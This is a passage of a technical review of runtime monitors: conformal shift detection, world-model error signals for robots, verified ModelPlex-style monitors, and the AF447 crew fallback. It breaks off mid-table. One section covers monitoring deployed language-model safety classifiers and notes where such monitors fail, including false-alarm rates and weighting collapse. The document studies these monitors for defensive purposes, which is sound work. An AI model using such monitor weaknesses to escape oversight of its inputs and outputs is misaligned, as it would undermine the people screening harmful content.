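They also measured how many observations WATCH needed to detect a concept shift, compared with Podkopaev and Ramdas's error tracking. The first two columns of results are for monitors with at most a 1% lifetime chance of a false alarm. The last two are for monitors with an average run length of 20,000.

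| Data | WATCH, lifetime limit | Error tracking, lifetime limit | WATCH, average run length | Error tracking, average run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast with a lifetime limit, but much of this advantage disappeared with the weaker guarantee. The weighting prevents unnecessary alarms, but it does not explain WATCH's speed, because an ordinary conformal test was about as fast in every case.

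The theory is weaker than it first appeared. Early versions of the paper did not state the assumption that the next observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the gap after using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the proofs. The experiments are unaffected, because the assumption holds for the covariate shifts that WATCH is meant to handle. However, once WATCH starts adapting, it also compares all new cases with the same earlier ones, so its bets are not exactly fair, and the lifetime limit holds only if those earlier cases represent the old distribution perfectly. Shaer and colleagues introduced their tax on bets to deal with the same problem.

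### Monitoring safety classifiers

Companies use safety classifiers to screen what people ask a language model and what it answers. Labels rarely arrive in real time, so a monitor may have only the classifier's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tests such a monitor on 800 simulated streams, 20 for each combination of four classifiers, five types of shift and two window lengths. The monitor uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream.

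The detector caught the shift in 86.8% of streams while raising no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With the shorter window, detection took 39.7 prompts on average. But the prompts before the shift were harmless and most of those after it were harmful, so even a safety classifier that works well should give them different scores. The author, Jun Wen Leong, acknowledges that the experiment measures detection of a change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy.

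Leong also tried to adapt to the shifts by weighting earlier cases, much as WATCH does. This failed for three of the four classifiers. Their internal representations of the prompts had so many dimensions that the old-or-new classifier could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It then gave every earlier case the minimum weight, so the weighting had no effect. For one type of shift, reducing the representations to 32 dimensions raised the share of prediction sets that contained the right answer by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another.

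To limit false alarms, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest test statistic in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of these values. He states that he has no proof that this keeps false alarms rare under continuous monitoring. On further streams without a shift, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. A betting test had measured rates of at most 1.0% without separate tuning for each classifier, but this limit isn't guaranteed either. With more varied traffic, like that of a real service, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor's false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high unless Leong recalibrated the threshold on representative traffic.

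## Can a learned world model recognise its own errors?

An agent can detect many of its world model's errors after acting, because the next observation shows whether the last prediction was correct. A monitor for a safety classifier, by contrast, rarely receives the correct answers. Detecting a world model's errors before acting is much harder, and the usual method can miss a change in how the world works if the world still looks the same.

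The timing of error detection matters because the agent uses its world model to choose actions. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action appear acceptable.

### How a latent world model makes predictions

Robots often rely on cameras, and predicting every pixel of the next image takes a lot of computation. A latent world model compresses each observation into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the history of the field that a model can be useful without producing realistic images, as long as its latent state keeps the information needed for decisions.

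DreamerV3, a widely used system by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, repeats three steps:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

The first step updates a memory h from the previous memory, latent state z and action a. The second predicts the new latent state from the memory alone. The third infers the latent state again once the observation x has arrived. The symbol ~ means that the program draws the value at random from a probability distribution. A Kalman filter predicts and corrects in the same cycle, but engineers write its equations, whereas f, p and q are neural networks trained on recorded experience. Other networks predict the observation and the reward from a latent state. The reward is a score for how well the agent is doing its task.

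DreamerV3 predicts further ahead by skipping the third step and feeding each prediction into the next one. Its policy, the network that chooses actions, learns mostly from these imagined sequences, so errors in the world model can cause errors in the policy.

The two main signals that a learned world model is wrong are prediction error, the size of the difference between the predicted and observed outcomes, and disagreement among an ensemble. An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same prediction task from different random starting values. Their predictions tend to be similar where training data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce. The agent can measure disagreement before it acts, because this requires only the current latent state and a proposed action, while prediction error requires the outcome.

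### Comparing predictions with what happened

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, built a monitor from prediction error. At every step t, a trained DreamerV3 agent predicts the next 16 observations. Once the real ones have arrived, the monitor computes the average error,

eₜ = (1/16) Σ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|, for i from 1 to 16,

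and does the same for the reward.

In one simulation, a two-legged figure walked normally for 500 steps before the experimenters raised gravity by 50%. The figure dropped to its knees, and the observation error rose with every fall. In another, a robot arm was holding a ball in place when the experimenters tripled its elbow's gear ratio, so the same command turned the joint further. The error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0.

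Earlier in the same run, the error had reached 1.5 while the arm was picking up the ball and nothing was wrong. A threshold high enough to avoid a false alarm during the pick-up would have missed the faulty elbow. But the error in the predicted reward also rose sharply after the fault.

Domberg and Schildbach also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick while it flew around a one-metre square. The prediction error peaked clearly and returned to normal once the quadcopter had regained its balance. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Some other changes did not raise the average error above the noise, although they often raised the error for individual measurements. Domberg and Schildbach warn that prediction error does not directly measure danger. For a car, an error in sideways position is more threatening than one in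 forward position, which the driver can easily correct.

A follow-up paper, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026), uses the alarm to start relearning. The alarm sounds if the observation error or the reward error moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling average. The agent then keeps operating while its world model and policy learn from new data. It discards data from before the alarm, which may reflect conditions that no longer hold.

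| Robot | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker, ten runs | Half the gear ratio in a random joint | Mostly recovered within 10,000 steps, or two minutes of simulated time |
| Simulated four-legged ANYmal robot, nine runs | A third of the previous top speed for the motors in one hind leg | Walked steadily after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes |
| Real car at 1:10 scale | Move from simulation to a real track | Drove steadily after about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes, and matched its simulated reward after about 40,000 |
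| The same car | Socks on the rear wheels | Settled on driving slightly slower after about 10,000 steps |

The monitor detected the first three changes quickly, but relearning did not always work. In another ANYmal run, the robot never settled, and the program eventually ended the attempt.

The socks made the car sometimes spin out on corners, which cut its reward by around 20%, but they hardly affected the average observation error. The error in the car's predicted turning speed rose sharply, but averaging it with the errors in the other measurements probably hid the change. Suppose there are 25 measurements, whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault shifts one of them by 5. The average absolute error then rises by only about 1.4 of its own standard deviations, well short of the three needed for an alarm. The sum of squared errors,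 which control engineers use in their chi-squared test, rises by about 3.5 of its own standard deviations. A rolling average can also hide slow drift, as a growing reference pool does.

Relearning during operation is also risky. The real car crashed before it adapted to the track, and Domberg and Schildbach note that this kind of agent has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. Repeated mistakes are acceptable for a model car but not for a full-sized one.

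### Steering away from uncertain predictions

To avoid even the first mistake, an agent needs a warning before it acts. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a system that uses ensemble disagreement as this warning.

UNISafe is a safety filter that checks each action a robot proposes and replaces it if necessary. It learns a value V for each latent state from imagined sequences. A negative V means that, according to the world model, the robot will fail whatever it does. Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If V for that state is above a small margin, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over.

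An earlier filter, LatentSafe, works in the same way but has no protection against bad predictions. Seo and colleagues describe a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a certain forbidden region. The world model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place outside. A filter that relies on this prediction will allow the manoeuvre. UNISafe therefore counts any prediction with too much disagreement as a failure in its own right. This lowers V for every state that inevitably leads to such predictions, and the fallback policy learns to steer away from them.

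Each network in UNISafe's ensemble predicts a bell curve for the next latent state. The program computes the entropy of all the curves mixed together, which measures how spread out they are, and subtracts the average entropy of the individual curves. The result is zero if the curves coincide, however wide they are, so randomness that every network predicts does not count as disagreement. For two one-dimensional curves with standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the formula becomes

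ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−d²/4σ²)).

This is 0.38 if the means are two standard deviations apart. If the curves are twice as wide and the means stay the same, it drops to 0.12.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration, which is related to the conformal p-values used in betting tests. For each trajectory in a held-out set, they find the level of disagreement that only a small fraction of its steps exceed. They then set the threshold high enough to cover most of these levels. With 99 trajectories and a target of 95%, the threshold would be the 95th smallest level. The level for a new trajectory from the same distribution then has at least a 95% chance of being at or below the threshold. This limits false alarms but not the number of wrong predictions the filter accepts.

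Detection depends heavily on the choice of threshold. In a test with the simulated car, the calibrated filter identified 95% of unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions.

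| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, without separating disagreement from expected randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it overrode the robot about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for LatentSafe. The version in the last row had slightly fewer failures, but it often kept the robot from finishing.

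In the hardware test, a robot arm played Jenga, taking a block from a tower and placing it on top. The world model learned from 720 trajectories, 90 of which ended in failure. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and fewer of them toppled it with UNISafe than with LatentSafe.

These results show that disagreement can prevent many failures when the training data are incomplete. But Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also be wrong about familiar situations, and they assume that no unknown disturbance occurs during operation.

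### When all the networks make the same mistake

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested what happens without that assumption. They trained a DreamerV3 world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery region in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed when the car entered the region and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Across different positions and directions of travel, the score was no higher inside the region than outside.

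The networks all agreed on the old speed because they had learned from the same data, in which the car always moved at that speed. Disagreement between networks measures how much the training data leave uncertain, and these data left no uncertainty about the speed. The slippery region is a concept shift, because the same action in the same place now has a different result. Adding more networks trained on the same data would not help.

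Another filter, ACoFi, also failed to prevent the collision. It becomes more cautious when its estimates of V are inconsistent from one step to the next. But it had learned V from the wrong world model, so the estimates could be consistent and still be wrong.

Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble can even fall while the prediction error grows. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied 50-step imagined sequences from Dreamer-type world models on four simulated control tasks, using an ensemble of five networks. When a sequence began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones.

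Berger and colleagues suggest that the predictions drift towards latent states that were common in training, where the networks agree, even if the real robot would be in a different state. The models also overestimated the reward, perhaps because a trained agent spends most of its time in states where it performs well. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a similar failure in a driving simulation, where obstacles disappeared from the predicted future. Disagreement detected this about as well as guessing, scoring 0.52 where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

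Other evidence better supports the use of warnings before an agent acts. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals: how much a prediction varied across repeated runs with different random noise, how much a predicted latent state changed after conversion into an image and back, and how much a prediction kept changing during the final stages of its computation. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal correlated strongly with the model's error, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

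However, the held-out sequences came from the same 200 tasks, so the physics had not changed. Part of the correlation may also reflect differences between easy and hard tasks. Hansen and Wang argue that such errors come mainly from gaps in the training data, and their signals seem good at finding those gaps. This does not show that the signals would also be good at detecting a change in physics, such as a car that suddenly moves faster.

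A model's uncertainty can respond to changed physics indirectly, once the effects appear in recent observations. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, built a world model that uses a short history of images, positions and actions and gives a standard deviation with each prediction. In a simulation of pushing a T-shaped block, these standard deviations were generally higher after they halved or removed the block's friction.

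Ward and colleagues also compared uncertainty with prediction error on recordings of a real two-armed robot plugging in data-centre cables. Uncertainty correctly classified 92.0% of the runs as normal or failed, and prediction error 87.9%. They think uncertainty is the better signal because a prediction can be right by luck even in an abnormal situation. That is plausible, but the test had only 16 runs, so the gap is less than one run.

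### Becoming more cautious after an error

Cao and Bansal's remedy is to make the safety filter more cautious when the observed error grows. They measure the error as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the observation:

eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖.

The program uses past errors to calculate a radius q that should usually be larger than the next error. The filter then searches the latent states within q of the prediction for the one with the lowest V. If even that state is safe enough, the robot carries out its action; otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

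The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021. Let α be the share of errors that may exceed the radius in the long run, and let missₜ be 1 if eₜ is larger than qₜ and 0 otherwise. After each step, the program updates a working value αₜ, which starts at α:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ).

The next radius is the (1 − αₜ₊₁) quantile of past errors. Cao and Bansal set α to 0.2 and λ to 0.05, so each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the radius, and each success raises αₜ by 0.01. Five misses in a row from the start reduce αₜ to zero, which makes the radius infinite.

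Adding up the updates over T steps gives

(share of misses) − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(λT), with t = T.

The working value can't fall far below 0, because below 0 the radius is infinite and there are no misses. It can't rise far above 1, because above 1 the method counts every error as a miss. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as T grows. With Cao and Bansal's settings, the share of misses after T steps is within 17/T of 20%, so it is within 17 percentage points after 100 steps and within one point after 1,700. This holds for any sequence of errors, however the world changes.

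The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an infinite radius would satisfy it by covering every possible error, but would make the filter reject almost every action. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius, using the errors from a set of calibration trajectories. The guarantee then requires the new trajectory to be exchangeable with the calibration ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. For a simulated robot arm, the share of misses is guaranteed to be at most 30% plus 17/T, with at least 95% probability. For a real arm, with 30 calibration trajectories and looser settings, the limit is 45% plus 17/T and the probability is 75%.

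A slippery region absent from the calibration data violates this assumption. The filter can also violate it by intervening, since the calibration trajectories may contain no recovery movements. Even when the guarantee holds, it limits prediction errors rather than accidents. V still comes from the flawed world model, so the filter may misjudge which nearby states are dangerous. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

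The error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery region, the radius grew, and the fallback policy steered the car away from the obstacle. The car crashed with all the other filters.

The results were more mixed for the simulated arm, which had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. When they delayed the model's observations or changed the length of its time steps, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi, but UNISafe had the fewest failures. This was partly because UNISafe stalled, as disagreement was often above the threshold and the fallback policy kept taking over.

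The experiment on the real arm replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Under each of three conditions, each of the four filters had 20 failed attempts to rescue and 20 successful ones to leave alone, for a total of 480 runs. Under ordinary conditions, all four rescued many of the failed attempts. When the tomato jerked suddenly out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the observations arrived ten steps (two thirds of a second) late, the best of the older filters rescued only half as many attempts as the new one. The new filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, which is twice as long as the others but within the arm's limit of 67 milliseconds.

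A filter that relies on observed error can react only after an error has occurred. This was enough for the car because when it first travelled further than predicted, it had not yet reached the obstacle. It would not help a robot whose first unexpected event is an accident. It therefore makes sense to use both disagreement, to avoid actions the model has little data on, and prediction error, to detect changes in how the world responds.

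### Failures on ordinary inputs

A world model can also be badly wrong when nothing has changed and nothing looks unusual. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to search for such cases. The search uses only inputs that the environment's ordinary rules allow, such as a different starting position, and does not tamper with images or break the simulator's physics.

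BasinLens is a program that searches for starting conditions under which a world model makes large prediction errors. Its main test used a simulation in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block, with a grid of 12,016 starting conditions. Each condition's score was the average of the four largest prediction errors in eight runs, with a penalty if too little happened in the runs. BasinLens fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick promising conditions anywhere on the grid. It also tries conditions that differ in one respect from the worst ones it has found.

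A directed search can find failures that random testing usually misses. With 64 tries, BasinLens found a score of at least 1.60 in 54.7% of searches, compared with 10.9% for random choice. A standard search method did so in 40.6%, which was not a statistically significant difference from BasinLens at this threshold. On some other world models, including two for Atari games, random choice or the standard method did best.

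The failures were tied to particular conditions, not just to bad luck in a few runs. On a smaller grid, Shi and colleagues measured new runs from the eight worst conditions and their immediate neighbours. These runs scored 1.25 on average, compared with 0.55 for runs around randomly chosen conditions. In another simulation, with two rooms, changing only the starting position raised the average error in predicted position from 13 pixels to 89.

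Average accuracy can hide failures like these almost completely. Judging by the success rate of random choice, about 0.2% of the conditions, or roughly 22 of 12,016, score at least 1.60. If a typical score is 0.55, fixing all 22 would improve the average by less than 1%. Shi and colleagues caution that their grid does not show how often such conditions would occur in real use.

Even if such errors are rare, an agent may meet them more often than random testing suggests, because a planner searches many actions for the one with the best predicted result. It is therefore especially likely to pick an action that looks good only because the model is wrong. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) based its tests on real incident reports and safety manuals, and found that world models that generate video often play down or leave out danger signs and severe outcomes, which makes dangerous actions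 look better than they are. Developers who publish an average accuracy score should therefore also publish the worst errors they found and how thoroughly they searched for them.

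## Can a monitor be proved to trigger a safe fallback in time?

Yes, but the proof has to assume a limit on how far the real system can depart from its model. It also needs a fallback that has been proved safe. Robots with learned world models lack one, because their fallback policies learn from the same world model that may be wrong. Control engineers can prove a fallback safe if it is simple enough to analyse.

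The usual design, called Simplex, has three parts. An unverified controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A monitor checks that controller's decisions and the sensor readings. If a check fails, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over. Engineers don't have to verify the first controller, but the fallback must be able to keep the machine safe starting from any state in which it might take over, and the monitor must switch to it before the machine leaves those states.

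A monitor that checks the safety condition itself, for example that a water tank has not overflowed or that a car has not hit anything, triggers too late. As Platzer points out in the lecture *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, the system is already unsafe when the check fails. Stopping and reporting an error, as an ordinary program can, doesn't undo a collision.

### Deriving the monitor from the verified model

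Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the monitor from the model that engineers used in the safety proof. The proof establishes a statement of the form

A → [(ctrl; plant)*] S.

Here ctrl describes the decisions the controller may make, plant describes how the physical system responds, and the star means that the two alternate any number of times. Square brackets mean "after every possible run". The statement therefore means that if the system starts in a state satisfying A, every state it can reach satisfies the safety condition S. Angle brackets, which the monitors need, mean "after at least one possible run".

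Mitsch and Platzer's running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller chooses a flow f at least once every ε seconds. The flow can drain the tank at up to 1 litre per second or fill it at up to (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level and x is the current one. Suppose a 100-litre tank contains 95 litres and the controller chooses a new flow at least once every 10 seconds. The controller may then add at most 0.5 litres per second, so the tank can't overflow before the next decision.

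The proof relies on an invariant J, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and stays true through every cycle of the model. For the tank, J is the condition that the level is between zero and the maximum. ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. In the table, x is the set of monitored values before a step, and x⁺ is the set after it. H is the set of physical conditions that the plant model requires, such as a level of at least zero.

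| Monitor | What it checks | Logical condition |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | Could the model have produced the latest change in the observations? | ⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ (x = x⁺) |
| Controller monitor | Does the verified controller model allow this decision? | ⟨ctrl⟩ (x = x⁺ and H) |
| Prediction monitor | Will the decision preserve J until the next cycle, even if the plant deviates from its model by up to δ? | ⟨ctrl⟩ (x = x⁺ and H and [plant with deviation δ] J) |

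The model monitor runs after the plant has responded. The other two run before a decision reaches the valves, so they can still block it.

For the tank, the model monitor checks that the flow was within the permitted range, that the time since the last decision is at most ε, and that the new level equals the old level plus flow times time. If the controller adds 0.5 litres per second for 10 seconds and the level rises from 95 litres to only 97 instead of 100, the check fails. In practice the model has to allow for some disturbance, or tiny errors would trigger the fallback constantly.

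The prediction monitor is stricter about decisions. If the real flow can exceed the chosen one by 0.1 litres per second, the tank could gain an extra litre over 10 seconds. The monitor would therefore reject any flow above 0.4 litres per second when the tank contains 95 litres.

These checks come from a theorem prover, which tries to prove that every possible observation fits the model. The proof fails because some observations don't fit, and the conditions left unproved become the monitor. This is safer than writing the checks by hand. In the tank's model, for instance, a timer restarts at zero in every cycle, and an engineer might wrongly require the measured time to be zero. The proving is finished before the system starts, so the running monitor only puts numbers into a formula.

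The main theorem is that the system is safe now if the model has a safety proof, the system started in a state that satisfies A, and every pair of consecutive observations so far has passed the model monitor. This holds because the observed steps join up into one run of the model, and the proof covers every run.

A second theorem is that a decision that passes the controller monitor preserves the invariant. The third is that if J holds now and the decision passes the prediction monitor, J will hold in every state the plant can reach during the next cycle, as long as the plant stays within the assumed deviation.

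Mistakes could still enter when programmers turn a verified formula into software. To prevent this, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, used several theorem provers to produce verified executable programs, which they tried on commercially available robots. The physical environment may still not match the model. The approach also works with machine learning. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes work that places a reinforcement learning system inside a verified "safety sandbox" and steers it back towards safety when it leaves the well-modelled conditions.

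### A correct alarm that comes too late

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry that blocks the road. Engineers have verified the car with a model in which full braking decelerates it at 8 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the deceleration, so the car needs 25 metres to stop. Its controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and the car travels 2 metres in that time, so the controller may keep cruising as long as the lorry is at least 27 metres away at each decision.

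But the road is icy, and full braking slows the car by only 2 m/s². It needs 100 metres to stop.

As the car approaches, every check passes. The model predicts that a cruising car gets 2 metres closer to the lorry every 0.1 seconds, and it does. These predictions don't depend on the assumption about braking. At 25 metres the car brakes. The model predicts a speed of 19.2 metres per second after 0.1 seconds, but the speed is 19.8, so the model monitor raises the alarm.

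The alarm is correct and the detection delay is only one observation, but the car is now 23 metres from the lorry and needs 98 metres to stop. The fallback is to brake as hard as possible, which the car is already doing, and it still hits the lorry at about 62 km/h.

The theorem guarantees only that the car is safe for as long as the checks pass, so this doesn't contradict it. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), a later paper, adds theorems about what happens after a failed check. It defines a fallback as any program whose decisions always satisfy the controller monitor. A bad decision is then fully recoverable, because the fallback can replace it before it takes effect.

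The theorem for violations by the plant is weaker than it may sound. It assumes that the fallback starts from the last state that passed the check and that the plant follows the model from then on. Neither holds in the example, because the car has already left that state by the time of the alarm and the ice continues.

### What the prediction monitor has to assume

To stop in time, the car needs a limit on how weak its brakes can be. Suppose the engineers assume that the real deceleration may fall short of 8 m/s² by at most δ. The car may then cruise for another cycle of length ε only if its distance d from the lorry satisfies

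d ≥ vε + v²/(2(8 − δ)).

The first term is the distance it covers before the next decision, and the second is the longest possible stopping distance.

| Weakest braking assumed | Shortest distance at which the car may keep cruising | Result on ice |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 27 m | Hits the lorry at up to 62 km/h |
| 5 m/s² | 42 m | Hits the lorry at up to 56 km/h |
| 2 m/s² | 102 m | Stops in time |

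Engineers who add δ to the prediction monitor also have to change the rest of the proof, because Mitsch and Platzer's theorem for this monitor covers one cycle at a time. If the invariant still requires only enough room to stop at 8 m/s², the monitor checks only that this will be true in 0.1 seconds, and the car will still get much too close. Because the ice lasts for many cycles, the invariant has to require enough room to stop at 2 m/s², and the engineers have to prove that the fallback preserves it with the weaker braking.

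To keep the guarantee, a car that always assumes ice has to stay almost four times as far from obstacles on a dry road as it otherwise would. If there were no limit on how far reality could deviate from the model, the brakes might not work at all, so the car could never safely move. Mitsch and Platzer make the general point that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. Their monitors can still detect deviations when they take a measurement, but the fallback is then only a best effort.

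The car could use different limits in different conditions, such as 2 m/s² near freezing and 5 m/s² otherwise. This would be more practical, but safety would then also depend on the thermometer being accurate and on the assumption that nothing else, such as spilled oil, makes the road as slippery as ice.

A test signal could also help, if the car braked hard enough while it still had plenty of room. Requesting a deceleration of 3 m/s² would reveal the ice, at some risk of a skid, but requesting 1 m/s² would not, because the car can brake that hard on the ice.

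### Monitoring with imperfect sensors

The checks so far compare exact values, but a monitor receives only measurements. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) assume that each measurement is within a known distance Δ of the true value. The monitor checks whether the model allows a transition from some value within Δ of the previous measurement to some value within Δ of the current one.

The monitor's check passes if there is one possible explanation, but the controller's decisions must be safe for every possible true value within Δ of the measurement, because any of them might be the real one. Under both conditions, the theorem again guarantees that the system stays safe as long as the checks pass. Mitsch and Platzer treat imperfect actuators similarly. The monitor checks whether some effect close enough to the command, such as slightly weaker braking, could explain what happened.

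A monitor that compares only two measurements at a time can miss slow drift. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of an aircraft that measures another aircraft's speed, which the model treats as constant. If each measurement can be off by up to Δ = 0.1, two measurements of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2, so the monitor has to accept any difference up to that size. The measured speed could then rise by 0.08 at every step without triggering an alarm.

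They solve this by keeping a running range of possible true speeds. Suppose the measurements are 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74. The first puts the true speed between 0.40 and 0.60. The second narrows this to between 0.48 and 0.60, and the third to between 0.56 and 0.60. The fourth requires a speed of at least 0.64, which is impossible if the speed is constant, so the monitor raises the alarm. The monitor only has to store two numbers, however long the system has been running.

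The proof assumes that the sensors are never wrong by more than Δ. Mitsch and Platzer leave broken sensors to other software, which has to detect the fault and correct the readings first.

### How confident should the system be in its assumptions?

A pass-or-fail check is awkward when the evidence is uncertain. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose estimating the probability that each assumption behind a safety proof currently holds, then combining these probabilities into one figure for the whole proof.

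Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its proof relies on six assumptions, but not all of them matter at once. Three always do: the vehicle must be in a state the proof covers, respond to commands roughly as the model predicts, and measure its position relative to the pipeline with limited error. If the vehicle has not detected an obstacle, it also matters that it has not missed one. If it has detected one, the other two assumptions matter instead, namely that the obstacle is real and that the error in its measured distance is limited. (The formula in the paper swaps the assumptions about missed and imaginary obstacles, but the explanation makes the intended version clear.)

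Leaving out the irrelevant assumptions gives a higher and more useful lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe. The true probability may be higher still, because a false assumption doesn't always lead to an accident.

The chance that all the assumptions hold depends on whether they tend to fail together. Suppose four assumptions each have a 95% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. If murky water tends to make them all fail together, it could be as high as 95%, and if no two ever fail together, it is 80%. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore want to model how the assumptions depend on each other.

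Their paper sets out a plan but reports no experiments. It also leaves open how the vehicle should react when confidence drops; deciding that would require identifying the failing assumption. The icy road is a hard case for this approach too, because a monitor that bases its confidence in the brakes on past stops won't lower it while the car is cruising unless it also accounts for the temperature or the time since the last stop.

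### Making the model the focus of assurance

Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, argue that engineers should concentrate on making sure an autonomous system's model of its surroundings is accurate. An autonomous car, for example, uses perception to build this model and then uses the model to choose actions. Even if machine learning chooses the actions, conventional software can check whether they are safe according to the model. Engineers must still show that the model is right, and testing alone can't do this because it would require hundreds of millions to tens of billions of miles of driving.

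One alternative is a monitor with its own simple sensors, such as automatic emergency braking. Jha and colleagues support such monitors as a last resort but warn that they can interfere with a good plan. For example, if a car moves over to give a cyclist more room, a separate lane-keeping monitor might steer it back towards the cyclist.

A monitor that evaluates whole plans needs a detailed model. If engineers build that model with conventional software, it will probably be less accurate than the car's main model and cause false alarms. If they use machine learning, they face the original problem again. Jha and colleagues conclude that the monitor should use the main model, or one built from mostly the same sensors and software, and that the whole system should be designed to keep that model accurate.

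The model only has to be "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe according to the model is also safe in the real world. It can wrongly rule out safe actions. A braking model would meet this standard if it assumed ice everywhere, but not if it assumed dry roads.

Jha and colleagues suggest maintaining the model by using it to predict what the sensors will report. Small errors lead to small corrections, but a large error counts as a surprise, and a slower process then has to work out whether a sensor is wrong or the world has changed.

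They contrast this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it stopped using her previous movements in its predictions, so it never correctly predicted her path. A system that gave more weight to its existing model would have had several seconds of her movement to use.

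This seems a good argument for keeping track of earlier observations, but Jha and colleagues offer no case study. Like other monitors based on residuals, their method can't detect weak brakes while the car is cruising.

In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give simple monitors a larger role. Engineers can thoroughly verify automatic emergency braking for narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph, but it may brake unnecessarily or cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding an intermediate safety system. If the main system mistakes a dangerous object for a cardboard box, for example, the intermediate system might classify it only as a possible hazard and change lanes early, so that the emergency brakes are not needed. The intermediate system doesn't have to be perfect, because its purpose is to make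 emergencies rarer.

Extra safety layers help less if they share an assumption. Emergency braking relies on the same brakes as the main system, so both may act too late on ice. A fallback should depend as little as possible on anything that could have caused the alarm.

### When the fallback is a person

Some systems have no simple safe state. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback is often the crew. Air France flight 447 shows how this fallback can fail even when detection works. The account here follows the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau.

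On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The measured speeds became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. One of the two co-pilots took control at once.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
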